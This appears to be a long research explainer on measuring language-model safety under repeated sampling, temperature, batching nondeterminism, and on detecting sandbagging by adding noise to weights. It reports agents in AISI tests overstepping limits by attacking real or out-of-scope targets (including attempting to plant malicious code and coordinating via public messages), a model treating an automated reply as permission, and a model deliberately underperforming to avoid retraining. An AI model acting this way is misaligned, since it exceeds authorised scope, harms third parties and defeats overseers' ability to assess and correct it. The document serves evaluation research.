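In Larsen's own sweep, full compliance with harmful requests was lowest at the highest temperature, 1.0, even though the flip rate peaked there. It was 3.0% of responses, compared with an average of about 6% across all four temperatures, based on the paper's label counts. Larsen suggests that high-temperature text may be too incoherent to count as help, but doesn't report how many responses were incoherent. Widespread incoherence would be a little surprising at 1.0, which is a common default.

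*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that the effect of temperature varied between experiments and between models. The first experiment repeatedly sampled Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, on a set of safety prompts. The model's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The second experiment tested four models on about 90 new prompts, five from each of 18 categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark based on risks named in regulations and company policies. As the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8, the failure rate stayed roughly flat for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and the same Gemma model, but fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

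Broadwater counted a response as a failure if the judge, GPT-4o-mini, labeled it anything other than "safe and coherent." Failures therefore include gibberish, as well as replies to harmful requests that give no dangerous help but never explicitly refuse. At temperature 0, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time on the second set of prompts, but only 5.4% of its responses were harmful. Gemma's flat failure rate mostly reflects replies that avoided the harmful request without explicitly refusing it.

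The same breakdown largely explains the fall in GPT-OSS 20B's failure rate. At temperature 0, 6.1% of its responses were gibberish, 1.3% were harmful and 0.5% failed to refuse. The failure rate dropped by about 5 points as the temperature rose. Harmful responses and missing refusals had accounted for less than 2 points together, so most of the improvement must have come from a decline in gibberish. This is plausible because greedy decoding can get stuck in loops, which a little randomness breaks. The drop is therefore very little evidence that the model became safer.

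The rise in harm with temperature is clearest in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *SafeChain* varied the temperature, top-p and top-k on two such models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the output of its R1 model. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the responses; it had matched human labels on 88.2% of 272 test responses. Safety got worse as the temperature rose, while top-p and top-k made no significant difference. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts that got five safe responses out of five fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2, so the at-least-once rate over five samples rose from 70% to more than 80%. That rate can rise while the average rate of unsafe responses stays level, so it isn't good evidence about the average.

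*SafeChain* also compared greedy decoding with each developer's default sampling settings on 12 reasoning models and two benchmarks. The average response was safer under sampling in 16 of the 24 comparisons. Small differences mean little because the greedy runs used 250 or 310 prompts and the sampled runs only 50 or 60, but there is no sign that ordinary sampling makes the average response much less safe. Sampling looks riskier when all the responses to a prompt are considered together. For Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 72.7% of sampled responses to one benchmark were safe, but all five sampled responses were safe for only 41.7% of the prompts.

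*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on models with extra safety training. Its method, PreSafe, trains a reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason. At a temperature of 0.6, PreSafe cut the attack success rate of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongReject, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. On WildJailbreak, whose requests are disguised, the rate fell from 64.4% to 18.8%. When the sampling settings were varied on two PreSafe models, the attack success rate generally rose with the temperature, and on WildJailbreak it climbed steeply above 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects.

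This result does concern the average, but the size of the rise is uncertain. Chen and colleagues define attack success as a failure to refuse, so a response can count as a success without giving harmful help. They also switched judges for this test, from DeepSeek-V3.2 to GPT-4o-mini. When they compared judges, GPT-4o-mini flagged nearly all the attacks that a majority of four models judged successful, but about 23% of the responses it flagged were false alarms by that standard. It could therefore misclassify some high-temperature nonsense as a failure to refuse.

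The effect of temperature also depends on the model family. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on several versions of Llama and Mistral models, averaging results over five random seeds. The average harmfulness score was higher at 0.7 for every Llama-based model, but temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models.

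### Why consistency and average harm come apart

Suppose that at temperature zero a model answers a share $f$ of the test prompts unsafely and refuses the rest. At some higher temperature, each prompt that it used to refuse gets an unsafe response with average probability $a$. Each prompt that it used to answer unsafely gets a refusal, or something useless, with average probability $b$. The per-response failure rate then changes by

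$$(1-f)\,a - f\,b$$

Both $a$ and $b$ make the labels less consistent, but they pull the average in opposite directions. Suppose the temperature gives every prompt a 10% chance of departing from its greedy label, so that $a$ and $b$ are both 10%. For five responses per prompt, the results are:

| Share of prompts answered unsafely at zero | Failure rate at the higher temperature | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
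| 10% | 18% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 82% | 41% |

The flip rate is 41% in every row, but average harm rises, stays the same or falls depending only on its starting level. The 49-setting experiment on Llama 2 is an example of this pattern, since prompts moved in both directions and the average hardly changed.

Most safety-trained models are like the top row because they refuse most benchmark prompts. The formula suggests that harm should usually rise with temperature for these models, unless $b$ is much larger than $a$. When $f$ is 5%, $b$ has to be 19 times $a$ for the average to stay the same.

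Raising the temperature could plausibly disrupt harmful answers more than refusals. A harmful answer has to stay coherent for hundreds of tokens to be useful, while a refusal is finished after a sentence, so randomness has more chances to spoil the answer. Models may also comply less consistently than they refuse. Within each of Larsen's four models, prompts with more compliance were less stable, with correlations from −0.47 to −0.70. Part of that correlation is automatic, because most prompts were refused every time, and a prompt that got any compliance counted as a flip unless the model complied every time.

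*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains the best measurements of refusals changing to other responses. The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they drew ten samples each at temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Three judge models decided by majority vote which responses were refusals. At 2.0, the models still refused 91.9% of the time on average, with figures ranging from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9%. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

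These figures put $a$ at 8% at most, even at a temperature far above normal use. The true value may be lower because a lost refusal isn't always an unsafe response. The study counts incoherent text as a lost refusal, and about half of its 2,650 prompts are harmless requests that a model should answer. If a model wrongly refuses one of those at temperature zero and answers it at 2.0, that also counts as a lost refusal, although the answer is an improvement.

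Howard and colleagues give no matching figure for $b$, so we can't tell from their results whether average harm rose. They selected prompts that the models refused, so the refusal rate started at 100% and could only fall. They also tested prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, and between 0.7% and 1.4% of the samples at temperature 2.0 were harmful.

Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, one of the three benchmarks, and 87 of those refusals began with the same few words of apology. At a temperature of 2.0, 43% of the samples on refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those, or roughly one in five of all samples, no longer matched any known refusal opening. Yet the model kept 93.4% of its refusals on this benchmark, so most samples that lost the stock apology must have refused in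 other words.

Reasoning models may be more vulnerable to a higher temperature because they make many more random draws before they reach an answer. Chen and colleagues found that turning off the written reasoning of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model cut its attack success rate on StrongReject from 70.9% to 3.1%, so the reasoning evidently leads to many of the harmful answers. A higher temperature could give that reasoning more ways to go wrong, but this is a guess that none of these sweeps has tested directly.

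A simpler explanation for why top-p and top-k did so little in *SafeChain* is that they only remove unlikely tokens. The openings that led to unsafe answers can't have been rare, because under greedy decoding the two models gave safe responses to fewer than half of the prompts on either benchmark. Truncation matters more for a model that usually refuses, as in the two-token example and the 49-setting experiment.

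### Are three samples enough?

Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt and says that this gives 95% reliability. The recommendation comes from a simulation on the Llama 3.1 8B responses, labeled by Llama 3.1 70B. For each prompt, Larsen took the most common of the 20 labels as the truth, drew a smaller number of responses at random, and checked whether their most common label matched. A second version did this separately at each temperature, with the most common of five labels as the truth.

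| Responses drawn | All temperatures pooled | Only 0 | Only 0.3 | Only 0.7 | Only 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 97.8% | | | | |
| 20 | 100% | | | | |

Each 100% is automatic, because at that point the sample contains all the data.

The simulation treats a prompt's most common label as the correct one, which hides infrequent harmful answers. For example, it counts a prompt that gets 18 refusals and 2 harmful answers as safe. Three responses drawn from those 20 will include no harmful answer 72% of the time, and the simulation scores each of those misses as a correct result. Even if one of the three is harmful, the majority label is still "refuse". Three samples therefore reach the "right" verdict of safe 98.4% of the time, although the model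 gives harmful help in one out of ten responses to this prompt. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 10% of the time, a tester needs 29 samples.

The figures are also less impressive than they look because about 83% of the Llama 3.1 8B responses were refusals. A tester who guessed "refuse" for every prompt without drawing any samples would probably match the majority label on a similar share of prompts.

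The 98.7% at temperature 0 can be misread in a similar way. It means that one greedy response usually gets the same label as four more greedy responses, but that label may not describe what users will see at the temperature they use.

Three samples are reasonable for finding out what a model typically does with a prompt, for instance to rank models by their usual behaviour, but far too few for deciding whether the model ever fails on it. The number of samples needed for that depends on how rare a failure the tester is willing to miss, and can be calculated from the probability of seeing at least one failure.

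Another of Larsen's results makes the risk look higher than it is. The paper reports that an attacker who keeps asking needs a median of two queries to get compliance, and that 69% of exploitable prompts get it within five. These figures cover only the 454 combinations of prompt and model, out of 3,504, in which at least one of the 20 responses complied. The other 87% never produced a compliant response. Across all the combinations, about 9% produced one within five queries.

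The paper says this creates an attack surface "even for prompts that usually refuse", but a median of two queries suggests that many of them did not usually refuse. If the expected number of queries is one divided by the compliance rate, as is standard, then half of the 454 combinations complied in at least half of their responses, and a single run would have caught most of those.

### Keeping refusals at high temperatures

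The simplest remedy is to use a low temperature, which Larsen recommends for safety-critical uses. This makes both refusals and failures more consistent, since a prompt that gets a harmful answer under greedy decoding will get one nearly every time. Some users also have good reasons to want high temperatures, such as getting more varied fiction or a wider range of attempts at a hard problem.

Howard and colleagues propose a way to keep the variety of high-temperature sampling without losing refusals. For each prompt, the software starts a greedy reply and compares it, token by token, with a list of the model's usual refusal openings. If the reply keeps matching one of them, the software finishes the reply and returns it. As soon as the reply stops matching all of them, the software discards it and samples a new one at the high temperature. The discarded tokens don't influence the new sample,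 so prompts whose greedy replies don't match a refusal opening get exactly the responses they would under ordinary high-temperature sampling.

At a temperature of 2.0, this check raised the share of greedy refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3%. The effect on repeated attempts was larger. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell from 14.5–38.2% to 1.5–11.9%, depending on the model. The check adds little delay because most non-refusals can be identified within a few tokens. It increased the median response time for prompts that the model didn't refuse by 2.2% to 4.3%, whereas generating a full greedy reply first nearly doubled it. A variant that predicts refusals from the model's internal activations added at most 0.5%.

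Howard and colleagues also tried screening prompts with safety classifiers. Two of these preserved about as many refusals but sent many more ordinary prompts to greedy decoding. In the worst case, this happened to 77% of the JailbreakBench prompts that the model would have answered, which defeats the purpose of a high temperature.

Most of the refusals that are still lost have unusual wording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the check failed to detect 20% of greedy refusals, often because they opened with a deflection or a phrase that wasn't on the list. The software then sampled a reply at temperature 2.0 in those cases, and about a fifth of these samples weren't refusals, so the model lost 4.3% of its refusals overall. Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.1%, because its refusals are easier to detect.

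The method is limited by the model's greedy decisions. It doesn't stop the model from answering a harmful request that it already answers at temperature zero, and it preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests. It also works only where the operator controls the sampling software. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the check out, so a developer who releases one still needs to know how the model behaves at high temperatures without the check.

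## What varies when the temperature cannot be changed?

At temperature zero, the software doesn't draw tokens at random, but the same prompt can still get different replies. On some closed models, which developers run on their own servers and don't release, testers can't set the temperature. In both cases, testers can repeat the same request and compare the replies.

### Why temperature zero can give several answers

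With greedy decoding, identical scores would always give identical text. In practice the scores shift slightly between runs. A common explanation blamed parallel hardware. A graphics card does thousands of calculations at once, and if it added up the results in whatever order they finished, the total would vary at random. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines rejected this explanation in September 2025, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The software developer Simon Willison quotes their main points. The calculation behind each token usually contains no step that depends on finishing order, and the real cause is that the number of requests on the server keeps changing. It works like this:

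1. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, in a batch. The busier the server, the larger the batch.
2. Each score comes from long chains of sums, many with thousands of terms. The kernels, which are the small programs that do this arithmetic, may split up a sum differently for different batch sizes, so they add the terms in a different order.
3. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order affects the total. In an extreme case, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.
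4. The scores move by a tiny amount, which changes the chosen token only if the top two are almost tied.
5. The model continues from the new token, and from there the two texts can grow further and further apart.

In the two-token example, "refuse" led "comply" by 4 points, a gap too large for this kind of rounding error to close. Suppose instead that "refuse" scores 6 and "comply" scores 5.996, which are neighbouring values in FP16, a common 16-bit number format. If rounding raises "comply" by two such steps, to 6.004, greedy decoding switches from always refusing to always complying. At a temperature of 1, the same shift would only raise the chance of "comply" from 49.9% to 50.1%. Greedy decoding therefore removes the randomness of the draw but makes the output very sensitive to tiny errors on the few prompts where the top two scores are almost equal.

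Thinking Machines' remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article by a company that sells code-editing software, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different texts, and that all the outputs matched with batch-invariant kernels. It puts the computing overhead of full determinism at about 34%.

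### How often it changes a refusal

Most differences in wording don't change the safety label. Larsen compared the five greedy responses to each of 876 harmful requests. Qwen 2.5 7B gave more than one text for 82.4% of the requests, but its responses got more than one safety label for only 9.2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, on the same software, the shares were 26.6% and 5.1%.

Some of those label changes came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which labelled the responses at its default temperature of 1.0 and sometimes gave identical texts different labels. Among prompts with five identical responses, this happened for 1 of 643 with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature zero, and probably many more. If it was equally inconsistent on the other 722 Qwen prompts, it would have caused about 42 more flips, bringing its share to more than half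 of the total.

Larsen suggests separating the two sources with a repeatable judge and software settings that make each calculation run the same way every time. Those settings may not be enough if He and colleagues are right about the cause, because a calculation can be repeatable for a given batch and still give a different result when the batch changes.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kadadekar (2026) directly tested how batching affects refusals. The paper combines four experiments at temperature zero. The basic design compares responses to the same prompt at batch sizes from 1 to 32. It includes ordinary exam questions to check whether batching changes refusals in particular or answers in general.

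The first experiment used three small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Automatic scoring found changed labels in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the exam comparisons, which suggested that refusals were less stable than exam answers. One reviewer then read 63 apparent label changes and found that only 17 were genuine. The rest were scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a change of decision. Correcting for these errors lowered the safety rate to about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected exam rate. On a test the size of Larsen's, that would be one or two changed labels.

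A larger experiment with 15 models also found no special weakness in refusals. Labels on safety prompts changed 0.94 times as often as labels on exam questions, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 the other way. The rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. The type of safety training didn't predict which models' labels changed more often, but the share of responses whose text changed did, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a label can't change unless the text does. This experiment also used pattern-matching to label responses, but without the manual check that had removed most of the label changes in the first experiment.

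The third experiment tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. It found no overall effect, but it could only have detected a change of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch. Of the 31 flips with a clear direction, 28 went towards unsafe answers, the opposite of the pattern in the 15-model experiment. With so few flips, neither pattern is good evidence that batching generally makes models safer or less safe.

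The last experiment gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Kadadekar took 55 responses whose scores had changed in the first experiment and re-ran them on the same machine with two sets of kernels. Twenty-two labels flipped with the ordinary kernels, while no labels or texts changed with the batch-invariant ones. Kadadekar chose these cases because they had flipped before, so 22 out of 55 doesn't estimate how often labels flip in general. But only the kernels differed between the two conditions, so the result strongly supports the batching explanation, at least for these three small models on this software.

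Kadadekar's 0.16% is far below Larsen's flip rates of 5% to 12% at temperature zero, mostly because the two studies count different things. Larsen compared five responses per prompt, counted changes between a refusal and a partial answer, and used a judge that added noise. Larsen's models were also larger, so batching may affect them more. Still, rounding probably changes refusals much less often than 5% to 12% of the time. This will hardly change a benchmark average, but a tester who needs the same answer to one prompt every time should use batch-invariant kernels.

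### Sampling controls on closed models

Testers can install those kernels only on a model they run themselves. With a closed model, the developer chooses the kernels, and other customers' traffic affects the batch size. Each repeated request to a busy service is therefore also a small, uncontrolled test of batching.

Developers have also restricted the sampling settings. OpenAI fixed the temperature and top-p at 1 for o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic accepted temperatures from 0 to 1 but didn't allow changes when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was writing out its reasoning. Google accepted values from 0 to 2 for its Gemini models but advised developers to leave Gemini 3 at its default of 1. These rules differ between models from the same company and change with new releases, so testers need to check the documentation for the exact version they test.

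A safety test is still useful when the temperature is fixed at 1, because users get the same setting and repeated samples still vary plenty. But the tester can't find out whether a model that looks safe at 1 would also be safe at 0.3 or 1.5.

The published sweeps don't cover frontier models from 2026. Larsen, Prasad and Pal, and Howard and colleagues all tested open-weight models, and the closed model in Broadwater's sweep was GPT-4o, from 2024. Developers may have run sweeps on newer models privately, but applying the published curves to a model like GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, would be guesswork.

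### What OpenAI reports about repeated attempts

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no temperature or other sampling setting in its passages on jailbreak tests, but it does account for repeated attempts. In one test, an automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and adapts to its replies. If the attacker has a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$. The pass rate is therefore one minus the at-least-once rate. OpenAI plots it against $n$, which shows how protection weakens as the attacker makes more attempts.

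OpenAI uses an average to measure a different threat, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for the model to read. The share of queries on which the model withstood such an attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every try had the same chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries would fall from 98% to 19%. The 98% and 19% are upper limits, because successes probably cluster in particular attacks. The improvement is large on either measure, but 19% is a better guide than 99.79% to what a persistent attacker might achieve.

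OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but doesn't explain in that passage whether they cover differences between repeated runs, between prompts, or both. It warns that its evaluations vary somewhat, and that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Comparing numbers from two system cards is therefore risky, even when the test has the same name.

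### Ten runs out of 122

Repetition is especially useful for testing agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next. One unusual choice can change the rest of a run, and small risks accumulate over many steps. If an agent has a 1 in 2,300 chance of doing something unsafe at each of 200 independent steps, about 8% of its runs will include an unsafe action.

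The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar rate by accident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks in July 2026, with 122 runs across seven models. AISI had given the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

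Ten in 122 is 8.2%. At that rate, a single run misses the behaviour 92% of the time, and thirty independent runs miss it about 8% of the time. However, the pooled rate doesn't describe any of the models well. AISI's counts imply this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Chance that one run misses it | Chance that thirty runs miss it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
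| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 79% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 97% | 42% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | | |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 92% | 8% |

If the observed rates are right, thirty runs would be more than enough to catch the behaviour in Mythos 5 but could easily miss it in GPT-5.6 Sol. The Sol rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single run.

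Even the rate for Mythos 5 is hard to interpret, because its runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one agent's sustained line of activity. The nine affected runs therefore provide less information than nine separate incidents would, and a new set of 43 runs could produce far more or far fewer affected runs.

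The conditions also changed between runs. The exercise compared two simulated networks, and mistakes in some task prompts led the agent to infer that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. Agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistakes don't explain all of the behaviour. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The 8.2% figure is a good reason to run agent tests many times, but it doesn't reliably predict what the next test will find.

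### The same behaviour in simulation

If the tester resets a simulation before each run, it can keep agents from leaving anything behind for later runs. AISI published such a test on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The cyber classifiers were again off.

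If the runs were independent, a tester would need nine runs of Astra and 47 of Sol for a 95% chance of catching the behaviour in each. Ten runs of each would catch it 97% of the time in Astra but only about half the time in Sol, so the tester could easily conclude that Sol never does this.

If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits the two percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The 95% intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference between the models would be fairly clear, but the exact rates would not.

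Some details of the setup probably affected the rates. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply left the decision to the model. Astra sometimes treated this as a yes, even when its reasoning showed it suspected the reply was automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A plain "no" might have lowered Astra's rate, but the reply can't be the whole explanation, because Astra still completed an occasional attack after AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the task to a list of local systems. AISI considers the main limitation to be that a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation.

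### How much the scenario matters

Tests of whether GPT-5.6 Sol stays within its limits have produced widely varying results. It took unsanctioned action in 1 of 35 runs with real internet access and completed the simulated attack in 6.3% of runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports a 12.6% rate of attempted cheating in AISI's cyber tests, where cheating means taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal. The security company Socket's article *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's figure that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time.

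These tests count different things, so the rates should differ. More surprisingly, the ranking of the two models reverses. OpenAI reported 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra, while AISI found that Astra attacked out-of-scope software more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct, since Astra may respect limits better than Sol in the kind of task OpenAI used and worse in the kind AISI used. More runs of either test would make its rate more precise, but resolving the disagreement requires more scenarios.

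Repeating a test sometimes adds little. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes an AISI test of hacking ability in which the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. One run of each model would have given the same ranking. The test measured what the models can do when they try, which can be far more consistent than whether they break a rule along the way.

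Repeated runs can also be expensive. AISI put the median cost of a successful run in that exercise at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so thirty would cost roughly $5,000 and $13,000 respectively. AISI's free tool, optstop, saves money by continuing to test where results are uncertain and stopping where estimates are precise or stable enough. Testers looking for rare unsafe behaviour should set the stability threshold carefully, because results from a model like Sol can look stable after ten clean runs.

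## What does fuzzing add, and can it uncover hidden behaviour?

Fuzzing can bring out replies that repeated sampling would almost never find, because it changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, not just which token is drawn. Randomly rewording the prompt produces varied answers even at temperature zero. Researchers also add noise inside the model to look for abilities that it is hiding, which has worked well in simple cases and poorly in harder ones.

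Most of this work concerns sandbagging, or performing below one's ability on a test. Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and a model that sandbags on these tests could look much safer than it is.

### Why noise might work where sampling fails

Suppose a model knows that the answer to a four-option question is A, but someone has trained it to answer B. Let B have a score of 6 and the other three options a score of 2 each. The chance of A is 1.7% at a temperature of 1 and 9.6% at a temperature of 2. At very high temperatures it approaches 25%, the rate for random guessing. The chances of C and D rise just as fast, so the extra correct answers aren't evidence that the model knows the answer. No temperature makes A the most likely answer, but the noise added by fuzzing can lift A's score above B's.

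Random noise could just as easily lift C or D above B. The method therefore depends on the hypothesis that concealment is more fragile than the ability it conceals. A model learns maths from a huge amount of text, while the concealment may depend on one instruction in the prompt or a short round of extra training. If so, some amount of noise should break the concealment but leave most of the ability intact. As the noise increases, a sandbagging model's score would then rise before it falls, while an honest model's score would only fall.

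The hypothesis could easily fail on hard tasks. One mistake can ruin a long program, so fuzzing may disrupt the model's ability to write long programs before it disrupts the concealment.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested the idea on open-weight models. They first published the work in December 2024 and later expanded it. Their procedure has six steps:

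1. Give the unmodified model an ordinary test and record its score, $b$.
2. Make a copy and add a random number to each weight. The numbers come from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, so a larger $\sigma$ means stronger noise.
3. Give the noisy copy the same test.
4. Repeat with fresh noise for each value of $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01, in steps of 0.0001. Above 0.01 the models became incoherent.
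5. Run the whole sweep five times with different random numbers. Each sweep is one trial.
6. Find the highest score, $m$, and calculate the improvement ratio, $m/b$.

Each test takes about 500 noisy copies of the model. The tester doesn't need to understand the weights or know how the concealment works. For larger experiments, Tice and colleagues used a faster version that adds the noise through small add-on matrices.

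The highest of 500 scores is partly luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a 100-question test is 60%. If the 500 scores were independent, the best would be about 75%, which is a ratio of 1.25 to the true accuracy even though the model is hiding nothing. In practice, luck raises the best score less than this, because slightly noisy copies of the model give mostly the same answers and very noisy copies do badly. The honest models in these experiments had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. A tester can remove most of the luck by using half of the questions to choose the noise and the other half to measure the improvement.

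### Strong results on simple cases

Tice and colleagues made models underperform in three ways. They told some models to get questions wrong. They also used password-locked models, which earlier researchers had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. In the third set-up, the model read a document that gave it a reason to do badly. In each case they compared the model with a control, such as the same model with the password. These are some of the results:

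| Model | Test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio, control | Ratio, sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B | School science | Instruction | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | School maths | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
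| Mistral Large | School maths | Document | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The sandbagging ratio was higher than the control ratio for every combination of model and test. A single trial was often enough to tell the two apart. On average, 82% of single trials on sandbagging models had a higher ratio than any control trial on the same test, ranging from 61% to 100% depending on the model. The success rate was 96% on school science but 58% on school maths, where the models had to write out several steps of reasoning. This fits the worry that noise will work less well on harder tasks.

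The ratio of 10.29 is less impressive than it looks. A score can't exceed 100%, so the Phi-3 model's average starting score must have been below about 10%. Guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, so noise that made the answers random would have raised the score to at least two and a half times its starting value. A tester could also suspect hidden knowledge without adding noise, since a model that gets 90% of such questions wrong must know many of the answers. The Llama and Mistral results are better evidence of hidden knowledge, because those models were instructed to get about three-quarters of the answers wrong, which gives roughly the same score as guessing.

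Mistral Large underperformed without being told to. The prompt asked for its best work, but the model then read in a developer note that scoring above 5% in arithmetic would prevent its deployment and lead to training that removed its knowledge of the subject. It solved about 67% of 30 problems and wrote in its reasoning that it would answer incorrectly to stay within the safe range. Two noisy copies solved all 30, and their reasoning didn't mention the note.

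This experiment used one set-up with few problems, and the underperformance disappeared when the researchers removed a phrase telling the model that someone was monitoring its answers. The model also sandbagged rather poorly, since 67% is far above 5%.

### Weak results in an auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from AISI and two other organisations, tried a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless. It gave two of the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead anyone looking for sandbagging. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that the red team had trained to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B unless the prompt contained a password. One, called Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, and the other, Oak, on a hacking exercise.

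A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made them. It classified only one model correctly, and two once it could train the models. The blue team didn't use noise. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so even a good result would not have shown that noise could identify sandbaggers without that knowledge.

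They first checked their version of the method on models instructed to sandbag, and typically saw scores double. The effect on Cedar and Oak was much weaker. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios overlapped too much to be useful for sorting individual cases. If the reported spreads are standard deviations and the ratios follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 1.10 would flag about 48% of the sandbagged tasks and 21% of the others.

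One reason for the smaller ratios is that these models had less to recover. The scores with and without the password show how high each ratio would have been if noise had recovered exactly the hidden ability:

| Model and task | Score without password | Score with password | Ratio for full recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar, reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75% | 90% | 1.20 |
| Cedar, science (GPQA Diamond) | 37% | 45% | 1.22 |
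| Cedar, noughts and crosses | 59% | 96% | 1.63 |
| Cedar, hacking exercise | 31% | 58% | 1.87 |
| Oak, hacking exercise | 28% | 41% | 1.46 |

A ratio of 2 was therefore impossible without exceeding the password-unlocked score. But full recovery on these five tasks would have given an average of about 1.5, so 1.094 is still poor. Cedar reached 1.25 on the reasoning and science tests, about what full recovery would give there, but noise often improved the unlocked version almost as much.

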